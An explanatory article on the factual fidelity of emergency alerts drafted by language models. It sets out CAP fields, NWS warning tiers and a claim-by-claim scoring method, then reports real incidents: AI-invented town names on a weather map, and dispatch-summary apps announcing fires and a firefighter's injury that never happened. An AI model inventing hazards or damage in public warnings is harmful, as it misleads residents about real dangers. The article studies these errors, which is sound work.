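# Factual fidelity of emergency alerts written by language models

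## From official bulletin to public warning

An emergency alert is a short public message that tells people about a nearby danger and what to do about it. Most alerts are based on a longer official text or data record, such as a weather office's storm warning, a river agency's flood forecast or a fire service's incident report. Emergency managers and software firms have started to use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write alerts from this material. The official text given to the model is called the source bulletin.

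The fidelity of an alert is its agreement with the source bulletin, not with what actually happens. An alert that exactly repeats a mistaken forecast is still faithful. If a model changes a forecast wind speed from 70 mph to 60 mph, the alert is unfaithful, even if the wind turns out to blow at 60 mph. An agency can only take responsibility for its forecast if the public receives the forecast it made.

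Few researchers have directly tested how language models rewrite bulletins. Much of the evidence comes from related tasks, in which chatbots give weather advice, models write forecasts or software translates warnings.

### From the forecast office to the phone

Suppose a thunderstorm is heading for a county in Kansas at 4:00 p.m., and radar suggests gusts of 80 mph. A forecaster at the local National Weather Service office draws a polygon around the area the storm will cross, chooses the expected wind speed and hail size, and sets an end time of 4:45. Software turns these choices into a severe thunderstorm warning that contains text for people and the same facts in code for machines.

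The coded version uses the Common Alerting Protocol (CAP), an international data format for warnings, and goes to the Integrated Public Alert and Warning System (IPAWS), which the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. *AWARE* (Melvin and Nguyen, 2025) describes IPAWS as a broker that passes messages from authorized originators to several channels: the Emergency Alert System on radio and television, NOAA Weather Radio, and Wireless Emergency Alerts (WEA). A WEA is a short message that sets off every compatible phone in a target area. Carriers broadcast it, and each phone compares its own position with the polygon. US rules allow the alert to overshoot the polygon by about a tenth of a mile.

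Sheriffs and city emergency offices use the same system for evacuations and chemical spills. According to *Effective Alerts and Warnings*, Sutton's (2025) testimony to a House subcommittee, a jurisdiction gets access after it buys software from a private company, one person completes a two-hour online course, and one person demonstrates sending a message in a training environment. Nobody has to show that they can write a message. For the monthly proficiency check, an office can send "Test, Test, Test". An office that starts drafting with a language model may therefore have no trained writer to read the draft.

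The same bulletin that goes to phones also goes to apps, broadcasters and websites, which restate it for their own audiences. A language model can be used at any of these stages.

Other countries grade their warnings differently. In the United Kingdom, the Met Office issues yellow, amber and red warnings, and forecasters choose the colour from a matrix of impact and likelihood. Taggart and Wilke (2025), in *Warnings based on risk matrices*, point out that some cells in the lowest likelihood row are yellow. A yellow warning can therefore mean a serious event that is unlikely to happen, so rewriting "yellow" as "minor" changes the message. Germany's four levels depend only on the strength of the hazard, while Australia's depend on the action people should take, so a model can't safely apply one country's scale to another country's warnings.

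### The CAP fields that carry the meaning

*Common Alerting Protocol Version 1.2* (2010), published by the standards consortium OASIS, defines the format. A companion OASIS document, *CAPv1.2 IPAWS Profile v1.0* (2009), adapts the format to FEMA's system. A CAP message has many fields, but checking a few of them answers most questions about whether an alert is faithful.

| Field | What it records | Permitted values |
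|---|---|---|
| Status | How to handle the message | Actual, Exercise, System, Test, Draft |
| Message type | Its relation to earlier messages | Alert, Update, Cancel, Ack (acknowledgement), Error |
| Urgency | Time left to respond | Immediate; Expected (within the next hour); Future (near future); Past; Unknown |
| Severity | Threat to life or property | Extreme (extraordinary); Severe (significant); Moderate (possible); Minor (minimal or none known); Unknown |
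| Certainty | Confidence in the event | Observed; Likely (above about 50%); Possible (about 50% or less); Unlikely (near zero); Unknown |
| Area | Where the message applies | A text description, which is compulsory, plus optional polygons, circles or area codes |
| Onset | Expected start of the event | Date and time with offset from universal time; optional |
| Expires | When the information lapses | Date and time with offset from universal time; optional |

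Urgency, severity and certainty are separate scales, but ordinary English often doesn't distinguish them. "Serious flood threat" could describe a Severe flood that is only Possible, or a Moderate one that is already under way. For an imminent-threat message, the federal gateway to the phone carriers accepts only Immediate or Expected urgency, Extreme or Severe severity, and Observed or Likely certainty, so a lower value on any one scale keeps the message off phones. If a vendor's software lets a model fill in the codes as well as the prose, one wrong word can send an alert to a whole county when it should have gone to no one.

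Status and message type are easy to overlook because they rarely appear in the readable text. OASIS defines a Test as a technical check that all recipients should disregard, but its description may look just like that of a real warning. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (Fadurudeen, 2026) reports that a weather-advice system built on Claude accepted Weather Service test products as real alerts. An Update replaces the earlier messages it refers to, and a Cancel withdraws them. A model that sees the description without the message type cannot tell a new warning from one that officials have just cancelled.

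The times also need care. Onset is when the hazard is expected to begin, and Expires is when the information lapses, which may not be when the hazard ends. If the sender leaves Expires blank, OASIS lets each recipient set its own policy on when the message is no longer in effect, so a rewriter who adds an end time has made it up.

CAP has no standard field for wind speed or hail size, the details readers most want in a storm alert. Senders put them either in the free-text description or in a general-purpose field called a parameter, whose contents vary between systems.

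### Watches, advisories, warnings and damage tags

The Weather Service sorts its products by name as well as by code. A watch means that the risk of a hazardous event has increased, but whether, where or when it will happen is still uncertain. People should get ready. A warning means that an event threatening life or property is happening, imminent or likely, and people should act. An advisory covers a less serious event that is also happening or likely, and that will cause trouble and could become dangerous for people who are careless. In everyday speech these words are near synonyms, but a writer who changes "watch" to "warning" to avoid repetition tells people that a storm that is only possible is likely or already happening.

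In 2021, the Weather Service divided severe thunderstorm warnings into three levels. The lowest has no tag and starts at gusts of 58 mph or hail one inch across. The "considerable" tag starts at 70 mph or 1.75 inches, about the size of a golf ball. The "destructive" tag starts at 80 mph or 2.75 inches, about the size of a baseball. A storm needs to meet only one of the two thresholds for a level. Only the destructive tag triggers a phone alert automatically.

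In the Kansas example, the warning qualifies for a WEA message because the forecaster expects 80 mph winds. Had the forecast been 70 mph, the warning would still have gone out by radio and through apps, but not as a WEA message. An alert that changes 70 to 80 therefore describes a storm that would qualify for a WEA message when the real one doesn't, and an alert that changes 80 to 70 makes the opposite error. The coded tag triggers the WEA message, so an error in the prose doesn't affect whether phones sound, but changing that one digit gives readers a false idea of which kind of storm is coming.

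### What a short alert has to contain

WEA messages began in 2012 with a limit of 90 characters, about the length of one short sentence. The Federal Communications Commission later required carriers to support 360 characters, though Sutton notes that many offices still send only the short version.

The writer should fit five elements into that space: the source (who is speaking), the hazard and its impacts, the location, the time, and guidance on what to do. Sutton draws this list from more than 70 years of research on how people respond to warnings. In *Content Mapping*, Sutton, Walpole and colleagues ran an experiment that compared complete wildfire and chemical-release messages with versions that each lacked one element. How much an omission harmed understanding, belief and decisions depended on the missing element and the hazard.

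Human writers leave out a lot of information. Olson's *A Decade of Wireless Emergency Alerts* analyzed 6,080 unique WEA messages sent between 2012 and April 2022. Of these, 69.2% were 90-character messages and the rest were 360-character messages.

| Content present | 90 characters | 360 characters | All messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 81.2% | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Hazard named | 70.3% | 80.6% | 73.5% |
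| Hazard described | 16.7% | 33.5% | 21.9% |
| Guidance | 64.0% | 88.0% | 71.4% |
| Time | 32.8% | 53.5% | 39.2% |
| Source | 26.6% | 52.1% | 34.5% |
| Complete message | 2.9% | 21.1% | 8.5% |

More than a quarter of the messages did not name the hazard, and only 16.4% gave the time the message expired. Extra room helped, but nearly four in five of the longer messages were still incomplete, so the character limit can't fully explain the omissions.

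The 8.5% figure circulates widely, and Sutton gave it to Congress without mentioning its exclusions. Olson left out National Weather Service messages, AMBER and other missing-person alerts, tests, updates, cancellations and messages in Spanish, so the figure mostly describes messages that state and local officials wrote themselves. It does not cover Weather Service warnings, which are the source bulletins in many proposed uses of language models. It also does not measure accuracy, since a message can include all five contents and get every one wrong.

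### What a language model does with a bulletin

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It receives the bulletin and an instruction ("write a 360-character alert in plain English"), then produces the alert one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens based on all the text so far. When the bulletin contains "4:45 PM", those digits become very probable where the end time belongs, and the model usually writes them. But it generates them the same way as any other text, with no step that copies the value from the Expires field. A fill-in template copies the value directly, but its prose is stiff and it can't condense a free-text description.

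Developers steer the model mostly through the instruction. *Harnessing AI with emergency alerts and warnings*, by the consultancy Guidehouse, describes one such study. The researchers gave their model detailed directions on the five contents, taken from the Warning Lexicon, a research-based guide to warning language. They showed it sample messages of 90 and 360 characters and told it to keep strictly to those limits. They also designed opening prompts to check for incomplete information. The check matters because a bulletin often lacks one of the five contents, and a model told to include all five can ask for the missing one, leave a gap or invent something.

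In *Alert! Crafting evidence-based warning messages with Generative AI*, Snair, Miller and Erwin use a mock alert to show emergency managers what goes wrong. After a simulated train derailment, everyone in the "ERZ" must "initiate SIP [shelter in place] protocols immediately". Snair, Miller and Erwin point out that few residents could say what either abbreviation means. Official terms can confuse people even when the words are plain. Sutton and co-workers found that a significant portion of respondents could not match the terms "evacuation warning" and "evacuation order" to the right actions, which are to prepare to leave and to leave now. Language models are appealing because they can produce a readable version of such a message in seconds, when the duty officer is busy with other tasks.

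The other attraction is translation. US rules have added support for WEA messages in English and Spanish, but many communities need other languages. *AI and the Future of Emergency Management* (Jensen, Riposo and colleagues, 2026), a RAND survey of the market, lists products that translate alerts into dozens of languages in real time. One listed product automatically captures government alerts and rebroadcasts them in synthetic speech in several languages. Translation adds a second rewrite, which an English-speaking official may have no way to check.

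In research at the University of Texas, people often perceived AI-generated messages as more credible than human-written ones, Texas Connect (2025) reported. Agencies want accurate alerts to be credible, but credibility does harm when an alert contains a mistake, since a fluent, confidently worded message gives people less reason to look for a second source.

### How widely emergency managers use it

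Nobody has a good count of the alerts that language models have drafted. The available evidence covers access, interest and habits, and it isn't entirely consistent.

The lowest numbers come from a 2025 Argonne National Laboratory survey of emergency management offices, summarized by Jensen and colleagues. About 23% of local offices and 58% of state offices had access to any AI, and 11% at each level had it in-house. AI was the least accessible of the eight technologies in the survey. Only 3% of state offices offered AI resources to local or tribal offices. Large jurisdictions had much more access to AI than small ones.

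Accounts from practitioners suggest much more use than that. In *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?*, an October article for Grist, Bittle (2026) reports that most agencies don't permit employees to use generative AI, but that most experts in the field think its use is probably already pervasive in state and local disaster departments. The article opens with a county emergency manager whose chatbot-made hurricane graphic was inaccurate. Markle Foundation's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026), which draws on workshops with emergency managers and other experts, gives a likely reason for the mismatch. Some participants had approved tools, but others described colleagues using personal chatbot accounts and entering only public information, because their organizations' guidance was unclear. A survey question about an office's AI resources could easily miss those personal accounts.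 The Argonne data are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field.

Alert writing is one of many uses of AI in emergency management, and not the most popular. Workshop participants in the Markle project were by far most interested in situational awareness, which means piecing together what is happening during a disaster. Their list of 40 use cases also included drafting public notifications, automating parts of the alert process, and translation. For *Investigating the Role of AI in Emergency Management*, Foubert, Park and colleagues (2026) interviewed 32 US emergency managers and sorted 136 uses into seven categories. Some of these were uses the managers only envisioned, so the total is a better measure of interest than of current use.

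Companies are already selling AI tools for emergency management, although the policies are not yet settled. Jensen and colleagues found 1,179 AI products from 717 companies with some relevance to the field, including tools that compose and shorten alert text. Established mass-notification platforms still use fixed rules to deliver alerts, and their newest addition is generative AI that writes messages quickly. The RAND team worked almost entirely from public information and did not test how any product performs. Even less is known about informal use, since an official who pastes a bulletin into a personal account may leave the agency with no record of the model's input or output.

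## What counts as faithful to the bulletin

Even a short alert can combine the right county, the wrong wind speed and sensible advice, so judging each claim separately is more useful than calling the whole alert "accurate" or "inaccurate". The method is to split the alert into claims, label each one against the source bulletin, and list the essential facts the alert left out. The person who labels the claims is called the coder, though software can do part of the labeling.

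Most of this method's ideas come from research on news summaries, question answering and computer-written sports reports. Very little of that research used emergency bulletins, so its definitions apply to alerts better than its error rates do.

### Labeling each claim

A claim is one checkable statement, such as a wind speed, a place or an end time. Whole sentences are too coarse a unit for checking. In the short biographies ChatGPT wrote for *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

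Each claim gets one of four labels.

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Supported | The bulletin states or implies the claim |
| Contradicted | The claim can't be true if the bulletin is right |
| Permitted addition | The bulletin lacks the claim, but an approved source contains it, such as an agency's standard safety advice |
| Not stated | The claim has no basis in the bulletin or an approved source, and the bulletin doesn't rule it out |

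A contradicted claim is a source conflict. A factual claim with the label "not stated" is an invented detail.

Definitions of faithfulness differ in how much inference they allow. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan et al., 2020) accepts paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the document. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo et al., 2025) is stricter and requires the document to logically imply the sentence. The stricter test suits alerts, and it still leaves a writer some freedom. If a warning runs from 6:02 PM to 6:45 PM, the alert can give those times or say that the warning lasts 43 minutes.

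Claims about things the bulletin doesn't mention are harder to label. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, point out that a source can fail to support a claim without contradicting it. If a bulletin doesn't mention fallen trees, an alert's claim that trees have fallen counts as not stated. But some parts of a bulletin are complete by design. A warning has one area and one end time, so an alert that gives a different area or time contradicts the bulletin, even though no sentence in the bulletin denies it.

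A blank field does not necessarily mean "no". The National Weather Service's *WFO Severe Weather Products Specification* (2023) requires every severe thunderstorm warning to include a maximum hail size, which the forecaster can set to 0.00 inches if no hail is expected. But a blank in another agency's data may only mean that nobody filled it in. In *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) asked models to describe restaurants from data records and found that some models often turned an empty field into a "no". A model that made the same mistake in an alert could tell people that no hail is coming.

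### Additions from an approved source

Researchers disagree about whether to count true additions as errors. Maynez and colleagues accept them if they improve the summary, but note that the field has no consensus. Niu and colleagues count them as errors, partly because the knowledge stored in a model can be out of date. For alerts, a list of approved sources avoids the dispute, because the coder only has to check whether one of those sources contains the addition, not whether it is true.

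In *CrisiText*, Gonella, Campedelli and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of about 100,000 model-written warnings this way, many of them based on archived official alerts. They gave the model official US safety instructions for each hazard, but removed the parts about preparing in advance because the messages were for people during and after an event. Two crisis communication experts reviewed 1,000 of the warnings. They found five with wrong suggestions and made small edits to another 38, such as shortening "loud explosion" to "explosion". The experts were looking for problem messages, not checking every claim against a bulletin, so these low numbers don't measure fidelity.

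Approved advice can still be wrong for the situation. When tornado and flash flood warnings overlap, the National Weather Service tells forecasters to choose advice for each warning that doesn't contradict the other. A coder should therefore check an addition against the bulletin first and the approved list second.

### Precision and recall

Two scores summarize the labels:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{supported claims} + \text{permitted additions}}{\text{all claims in the alert}}$$

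$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{essential facts the alert keeps}}{\text{essential facts in the bulletin}}$$

The precision formula adapts one from Min and colleagues, who measure the share of facts that a chosen knowledge source supports. Their formula has no category for permitted additions. They acknowledge that precision alone favors text with few facts. An alert consisting only of "Severe thunderstorm in northern Carr County" could score 100% without telling readers how long the danger will last.

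Recall makes up for this by measuring the share of essential facts that the alert keeps. A fact is essential if the recipient needs it in order to act, and the alert keeps it only if it gives the right value. If the alert gives no value, the error is an omission. *FineSurE* (2024) defines completeness in the same way, as the share of a document's key facts that a summary includes.

The recall formula in *FactCorrector* (2026) would not work for alerts. It divides the number of supported facts by a target number, K, and caps the result at 1. If K is seven, an alert could get full recall with seven correct details about the storm's track, even if it left out the end time. Measuring recall for alerts therefore requires a list of the particular facts an alert needs.

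That person should write the list before reading the alert, because the model's choices may affect which facts seem essential. For *UniSumEval* (2024), language models proposed the key facts of each text, and people then checked that each one was significant, correct and relevant. An emergency office could do this once for each type of bulletin, starting from the five contents of a complete warning.

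### A constructed example: Carr County

The following example is constructed. Carr County and Milton are fictional, and no agency issued either text.

Bulletin:

> Severe thunderstorm warning for northern Carr County until 6:45 PM. At 6:02 PM, a storm near Milton was moving east at 30 mph. Hazard: 60 mph gusts and quarter-size hail. Source: radar indicated. Expect damage to roofs, siding and trees.

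Alert:

> Dangerous storm hitting Carr County. 80 mph winds have downed power lines in Milton. Shelter indoors now until 7:45 PM.

The alert contains seven claims.

| Claim in the alert | Matching content in the bulletin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A storm is under way | A storm near Milton at 6:02 PM | Supported |
| The storm is dangerous | A severe thunderstorm warning | Supported |
| The affected area is Carr County | Northern Carr County | Contradicted |
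| Winds are 80 mph | 60 mph gusts | Contradicted |
| Wind has downed power lines in Milton | None | Not stated |
| People should shelter indoors now | None | Permitted addition |
| The danger lasts until 7:45 PM | 6:45 PM | Contradicted |

Two claims are supported and one is a permitted addition, so precision is 3/7, or 43%.

The addition is permitted on the assumption that the office's approved advice for severe thunderstorms includes going indoors. This is a safe assumption because the National Weather Service's *Thunderstorm Damage Threat Categories* (2021) gives taking shelter as an example of what to do when a warning comes.

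A place name in an alert is best read as the whole of that place. If the storm is only in northern Carr County and the alert says "Carr County", people in the south would think it was hitting them. A coder could still count the area claim as supported, because northern Carr County is part of Carr County, and that would raise precision to 57%.

The bulletin neither states nor contradicts the alert's claim that power lines are down. "Radar indicated" describes the forecaster's evidence and doesn't rule out damage on the ground. A warning can keep that tag after a confirmed report of severe wind if radar suggests that stronger gusts are possible. However, forecasters should include recent credible damage reports, so the lack of any in the bulletin suggests that the office had none. The Weather Service has an alternative impact text for 60 mph winds, "Tree and power line damage is likely." If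 the bulletin had used it, the alert could have warned of damage to power lines, but it still couldn't have reported that lines were already down.

If the damage is invented, its location, Milton, doesn't count as a separate claim, because there is no damage to locate. Min and colleagues handled a similar problem by letting coders set aside facts that depended on an earlier unsupported one.

Recall is measured against seven essential facts in the bulletin: the type of hazard, the warned area, the end time, the storm's position and movement, the gust speed, the hail size and the expected damage. The alert keeps only the type of hazard, and only if "dangerous storm" counts as "severe thunderstorm". It gets the area, end time and gust speed wrong, and omits the storm's movement, the hail and the expected damage. Recall is 1/7, or 14%. "Radar indicated" isn't on the list because it doesn't change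 what people should do, but an office that wants its alerts to convey certainty could add it.

A faithful alert would easily fit within the 360-character limit:

> Severe thunderstorm warning for northern Carr County until 6:45 PM. Storm near Milton moving east at 30 mph with 60 mph gusts and quarter-size hail. Expect damage to roofs, siding and trees. Go indoors now.

This alert has 206 characters and scores 100% on both measures. An alert within the 90-character limit has to omit some of the facts. "Severe thunderstorm in northern Carr County until 6:45 PM. 60 mph gusts. Go indoors now." uses 88 characters and has 100% precision, but it keeps only four of the seven facts, so its recall is 57%. An office that sends both lengths should have a shorter list of essential facts for the short version, because otherwise every short alert will look like a failure.

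The percentages can also hide errors. Adding three more pieces of approved advice to the bad alert would raise its precision from 43% to 60% without correcting any errors. Whole-sentence scoring would ignore the alert's correct claims and give it zero, since all three sentences contain an error. Precision also gives every claim the same weight, so a correct "shelter indoors" counts as much as a false report of downed power lines. Coders should therefore report the number of contradicted and not-stated claims (here three and one) next to the percentage.

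### Faithful alerts can be false

Valjakka and colleagues put the difference between fidelity and truth into two tests. Write $R$ for the reference text, $c$ for a claim, and $R \models c$ for "the reference supports the claim". An answer fails the faithfulness test if

$$\text{some claim } c \text{ has } R \not\models c$$

and fails the factual test if

$$\text{some claim } c \text{ has } R \models \neg c, \text{ or is specific and untrue.}$$

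Suppose wind really had blown down a branch that brought down power lines in Milton just before 6:00 PM. The alert's claim about the lines would pass the factual test but fail the faithfulness test, because nothing in the model's input supported it. A faithful copy of a mistaken forecast would pass the faithfulness test and fail the factual one. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a clearer example of a true but unfaithful claim, in which a summary calls water odorless although the passage says it has a smell.

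Another defensible standard is whether the text is true, regardless of whether the source supports it. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, asked coders to mark untrue statements in basketball reports, even if the data behind a report lacked the fact in question. If a program made up a team's next opponent and happened to be right, they did not count an error. They thought this was closer to what readers want, and it was easier for coders who knew the sport.

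Checking additions against outside facts works for basketball because the game is over and anyone can look up the score. At 6:03 PM, nobody can look up how hard the wind will blow in Carr County at 6:30. The bulletin is the best evidence the checker has, and a lucky guess in one alert is no reason to trust the next. Even where coders could look things up, Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of the unsupported additions in summaries of BBC articles were wrong. Their models are very old, so the rate is probably much lower for current ones, but a coder with only the bulletin still can't tell the true additions from the false ones.

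A faithful alert can still be wrong if the bulletin is wrong. The issuing office is responsible for correcting the bulletin and has procedures for doing so. If a Weather Service warning includes a county by mistake, for example, the office should issue a follow-up statement telling users that the county has been removed. If a model removes the county without saying so, the public is left with two conflicting messages that both look official. The model should flag the suspected mistake to a person instead.

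Coders need to know whether they are judging an alert's factual correctness or its faithfulness to the bulletin. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then had seven language models label the same answers. Most of the models agreed better with the people when asked about factual correctness than when asked about faithfulness. If coders are told only to "check this alert for accuracy," two careful coders could apply different standards.

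### Intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination

Researchers usually call unsupported model output "hallucination", and in work on summaries they divide it into two kinds. The *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one as output that can't be verified from the source. If an article reports that US regulators approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019, a summary saying they rejected it contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary also describes Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article never mentions, that is an extrinsic hallucination. In the Carr County alert, the 80 mph winds are intrinsic and the downed power lines are extrinsic.

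The alert labels correspond roughly to these terms and to two finer schemes. Bao and colleagues separate "benign" hallucinations, which readers accept because common sense or general knowledge supports them, from "unwanted" ones. Ding and colleagues call a sentence "out-dependent" if it follows from the document only when combined with outside knowledge.

| Alert label | Usual term | Bao and colleagues | Ding and colleagues |
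|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | Not a hallucination | Consistent | Explicitly or implicitly supported |
| Contradicted | Intrinsic | Unwanted, intrinsic | Contradicting |
| Not stated | Extrinsic | Unwanted, extrinsic; benign if true and acceptable | Fabricated; out-dependent if outside knowledge confirms it |
| Permitted addition | Extrinsic | Usually benign | Usually out-dependent |

The alert labels differ most from the literature in the last row. Standard safety advice and an invented road closure are both extrinsic, but an agency wants to encourage the advice and ban the invention. The table has no row for omission because a text can leave out nearly everything without hallucinating.

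The meanings of these terms have changed over the years. Maynez and colleagues used "intrinsic" for any misuse of material from the document, whether or not the result contradicted it. By that older definition, the claim about Milton is partly intrinsic, because the bulletin gives the town as the storm's position, not as the site of any damage. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, use "faithfulness hallucination" for output that departs from the user's instructions. By their definition, a 400-character alert would be unfaithful if the instructions set a 360-character limit, even if every fact in it were correct.

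Some distortions are hard to trace to a single claim. *Lost in Speech* (Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) has a category called context inconsistency for rewrites that distort a news article's emphasis or meaning without an explicit factual error. Thomson and Reiter's coders marked phrases that led readers to a wrong inference, for example in a sentence that seemed to place a player on the other team. In an alert, "Get to your storm cellar" could make readers infer a tornado that the bulletin doesn't mention. The coder should write out that implied claim and label it like any other.

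### Where coders disagree

Coders agree fairly well about clear errors and much less about borderline ones. Bao and colleagues, who deliberately chose difficult summaries, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.748 for summaries that were either consistent or clearly bad, and 0.58 when coders also had to sort out the questionable and benign cases. In Niu and colleagues' data, two coders agreed more often on whether a response contained an error (91.8%) than on which passages were wrong (78.8%).

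A glossary alone may not help, because a coder who thinks a word is familiar may never look it up. Thomson and Reiter's coders disagreed about whether a basketball team's "frontcourt" has two players or three. An emergency office would do better to settle common cases in the coding instructions.

Rounding can make an alert stronger than its source. If the source record has a gust of 58 mph and the alert has 60, a strict coder could object that 60 is more than the record supports. Ding and colleagues tell their automatic checkers to allow wording that is weaker than the document, but to treat anything stronger as fabricated. A forecaster would see nothing wrong with 60, because the National Weather Service itself prints its 58 mph criterion as 60 mph in warnings and gives gusts to the nearest 10 mph. A reasonable rule is to allow the issuing agency's own rounding unless it moves the storm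 into a higher category. For example, a measured gust of 76 mph should not become 80, because the destructive category starts at 80.

When an alert converts units, the difficulty is deciding how precise the new figure should be. Sixty miles per hour is 96.6 km/h, but "gusts of 97 km/h" sounds like a measurement, when the forecaster was choosing between steps of 10 mph. One solution is to convert the alert's figure back to miles per hour and round it to the nearest 10, as the agency would. An alert with 100 km/h passes this test because that is 62 mph, which rounds to 60, while one with 110 km/h fails because that is 68 mph, which rounds to 70.

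Coders may also disagree about place names when judging them takes local knowledge. Suppose a bulletin forecasts flooding at a river gauge two miles upstream of Milton without naming the town, and the alert warns of "flooding in Milton". A coder who lives there may call the alert supported, while one from elsewhere may not. Ding and colleagues had the same problem with a golf story, in which a summary changed "wear a green jacket" to winning the Masters Tournament. The change seems baseless to readers who don't know that the winner receives a green jacket. About 9% of the sentences in their data depended on outside knowledge in this way.

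It is reasonable for an alert to name a town, since Weather Service forecasters are supposed to identify threatened areas in their storm warnings by larger towns and familiar landmarks. An approved table that matches gauges to towns would make "river flooding near Milton" a permitted addition. "Flooding in Milton" would still count as not stated, because the bulletin reports flooding only at the gauge.

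Coders are most likely to be too generous with inferences about impacts. Flood warnings and flooded roads often go together, so "roads are flooded" feels like common sense. Niu and colleagues would call it subtle baseless information, a category that includes inferred details and "commonly observed norms". Under the strict test, the claim is not stated, because the warning can be right while every road stays dry. "Roads may flood" is milder, but it still needs support from approved impact text. "Don't drive through floodwater" can be a permitted addition because it is advice and doesn't report that any road is under water.

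Whether "dangerous" can replace "severe" is a closer call. The Weather Service issues severe thunderstorm warnings to protect lives and property, and a threat to life is dangerous in the ordinary sense of the word. But the agency's standard impact text for 60 mph wind mentions only damage to property and trees. Danger to people first appears in the text for 80 mph wind, which says flying debris "will be dangerous to those caught without shelter", and the destructive wind tag adds the phrase "extremely dangerous situation". Niu and colleagues use the term "subtle conflict" for replacing a word with one that implies a different severity.

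In the Carr County table, "dangerous" is acceptable as a plain restatement of what a warning means, but "extremely dangerous" would not be, because the Weather Service reserves it for a higher category. A stricter office could reasonably reject "dangerous" too. The alert's precision would then fall from 43% to 29%, and its recall would fall from 14% to zero because "dangerous storm" would no longer count as keeping the hazard. One adjective can change the scores of a seven-claim alert this much, so two offices can compare scores only if they use the same word list.

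Some errors have more than one possible correction. If the same bulletin also warned neighboring Dunn County of 80 mph gusts until 7:45 PM, the Carr County alert would have either two wrong numbers or one wrong county. Thomson and Reiter told their coders to choose the description with the fewest mistakes, which here would be one wrong county. For alerts, it makes more sense to hold the target area fixed and count both numbers as wrong, because the alert goes to phones in Carr County.

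Whether an alert may add advice that the bulletin doesn't give should depend on who has the authority to give that advice. An agency can approve "Go indoors" in advance for every severe thunderstorm, but "Evacuate Milton" and "Highway 9 is closed" are decisions about a particular place and time. Even protective advice can cause harm, since evacuating puts people on the road, possibly in the path of the storm. Orders and closures should therefore count as permitted only when an official has issued them for that event. The agency's list of approved general advice should specify the hazard and warning level for each item.

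## Invented incidents, places and hazards

The downed power lines in the Carr County alert were one made-up detail about a real storm. Software has also produced alerts about incidents that never happened, such as a school shooting, and complete weather warnings that no weather office had issued.

Most of the cases below come from apps that turn police and fire radio into written alerts, and the rest come from a map image and from material collected online. None involves a language model rewriting an official bulletin. The alerts reached people through apps, websites, text messages or social media, not as WEA messages. How far the cases apply to rewriting depends on the cause of the error, because working from a garbled transcript is a different problem from adding an invented fire to a clear bulletin.

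### Towns that do not exist

In January 2026, the National Weather Service office in Missoula, Montana, posted a wind forecast map for Camas Prairie, Idaho. The map showed a 10% chance of high winds in "Orangeotild" and showed that "Whata Bod", just to the south, would escape the stronger gusts. Neither town exists, nor do several others on the map. Mellen reported in *'Whata Bod'*, for the Washington Post, that the office had used AI to create the base map for its forecast.

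The agency said it had quickly corrected the map. The faulty map came down the same day the Post contacted officials. According to Gizmodo's *NWS AI-Generated Weather Predictions Are Making Up New Towns*, the replacement also looked AI-generated, though it had fewer errors. The previous November, a forecast graphic from the Rapid City, South Dakota, office had contained misspelled place names and the logo of Gemini, Google's AI model, but the Weather Service did not confirm that AI had made it. The agency told Mellen that its staff don't commonly use AI for public-facing content, but that it doesn't prohibit this.

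The Idaho map showed a real wind forecast with false town names. Like the downed power lines in Milton, the names were invented details in a genuine product. However, the map is weak evidence that a language model would invent towns in a written alert. An image generator draws a place name as part of the picture, and the result can look like lettering without spelling an actual name. A language model that rewrites a bulletin receives the correct names as text.

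The incident is better evidence about review, because somebody at a professional forecasting office posted a map with nonsense names that were very easy to spot. A text model would be more likely to put a real town in the wrong place, which a busy forecaster could miss more easily.

### Fires and shootings that did not happen

CrimeRadar, a free app from the company Scoopz, covers police and fire radio from all 50 US states. Its software converts publicly available dispatch audio to text, and a generative model writes a short summary of each apparent incident. The app then puts the incident on a map and can send users an alert. Dispatch audio is much less reliable than a bulletin because dispatchers often speak before any crew has reached the scene, so even a perfect summary may describe something that never happened.

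Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO*, a republished local newspaper report from February 2026, describes three Colorado cases in which the summaries went wrong in different ways.

On January 30, an app alerted some residents of the Frederick area that firefighters were battling a "commercial blaze" downtown. The app's software had mistaken radio traffic from a fire district training exercise for a real building fire. After a screenshot of the alert appeared on Facebook, a commenter in an office in the building replied that nothing was going on. The district explained the mistake in a post and plans to run future exercises on a channel that doesn't air publicly. Its spokesperson couldn't confirm which app had sent the alert, but CrimeRadar had a post about a fire in downtown Frederick.

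In late February, CrimeRadar sent an alert about an apartment fire in Longmont. The linked recording didn't mention a location, and the city had received no reports of an apartment fire. The post later disappeared from the app. Nobody has explained why the alert named Longmont, though the software may have taken the city's name from the radio feed that carried the audio.

In Boulder, the app reported that a firefighter had gone to the hospital after a medical emergency. No Boulder firefighter was injured that day. Dispatchers there use "fire rider" for a firefighter who travels in an ambulance to care for a patient, and the software apparently misinterpreted the term as "firefighter". The summary added that "the firefighter's condition was not disclosed", a stock phrase from news reports that falsely implies an official had confirmed the injury and was withholding details. That sentence comes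 closest, among these cases, to invention by the summarizing model itself, though a bad transcript may have prompted it.

CrimeRadar also gets many incidents right. On the day of the false apartment fire, it posted about 60 reports for the Longmont area, including accurate summaries of medical calls, a reported assault and a fire in a highway median. The newspaper did not say how many of the 60 anyone had checked, so the false fire does not imply an error rate of one in 60. The known errors across the country are not a representative sample either, because police are much more likely to hear about a false report of a shooting than about a false report of a minor medical problem such as a nosebleed.

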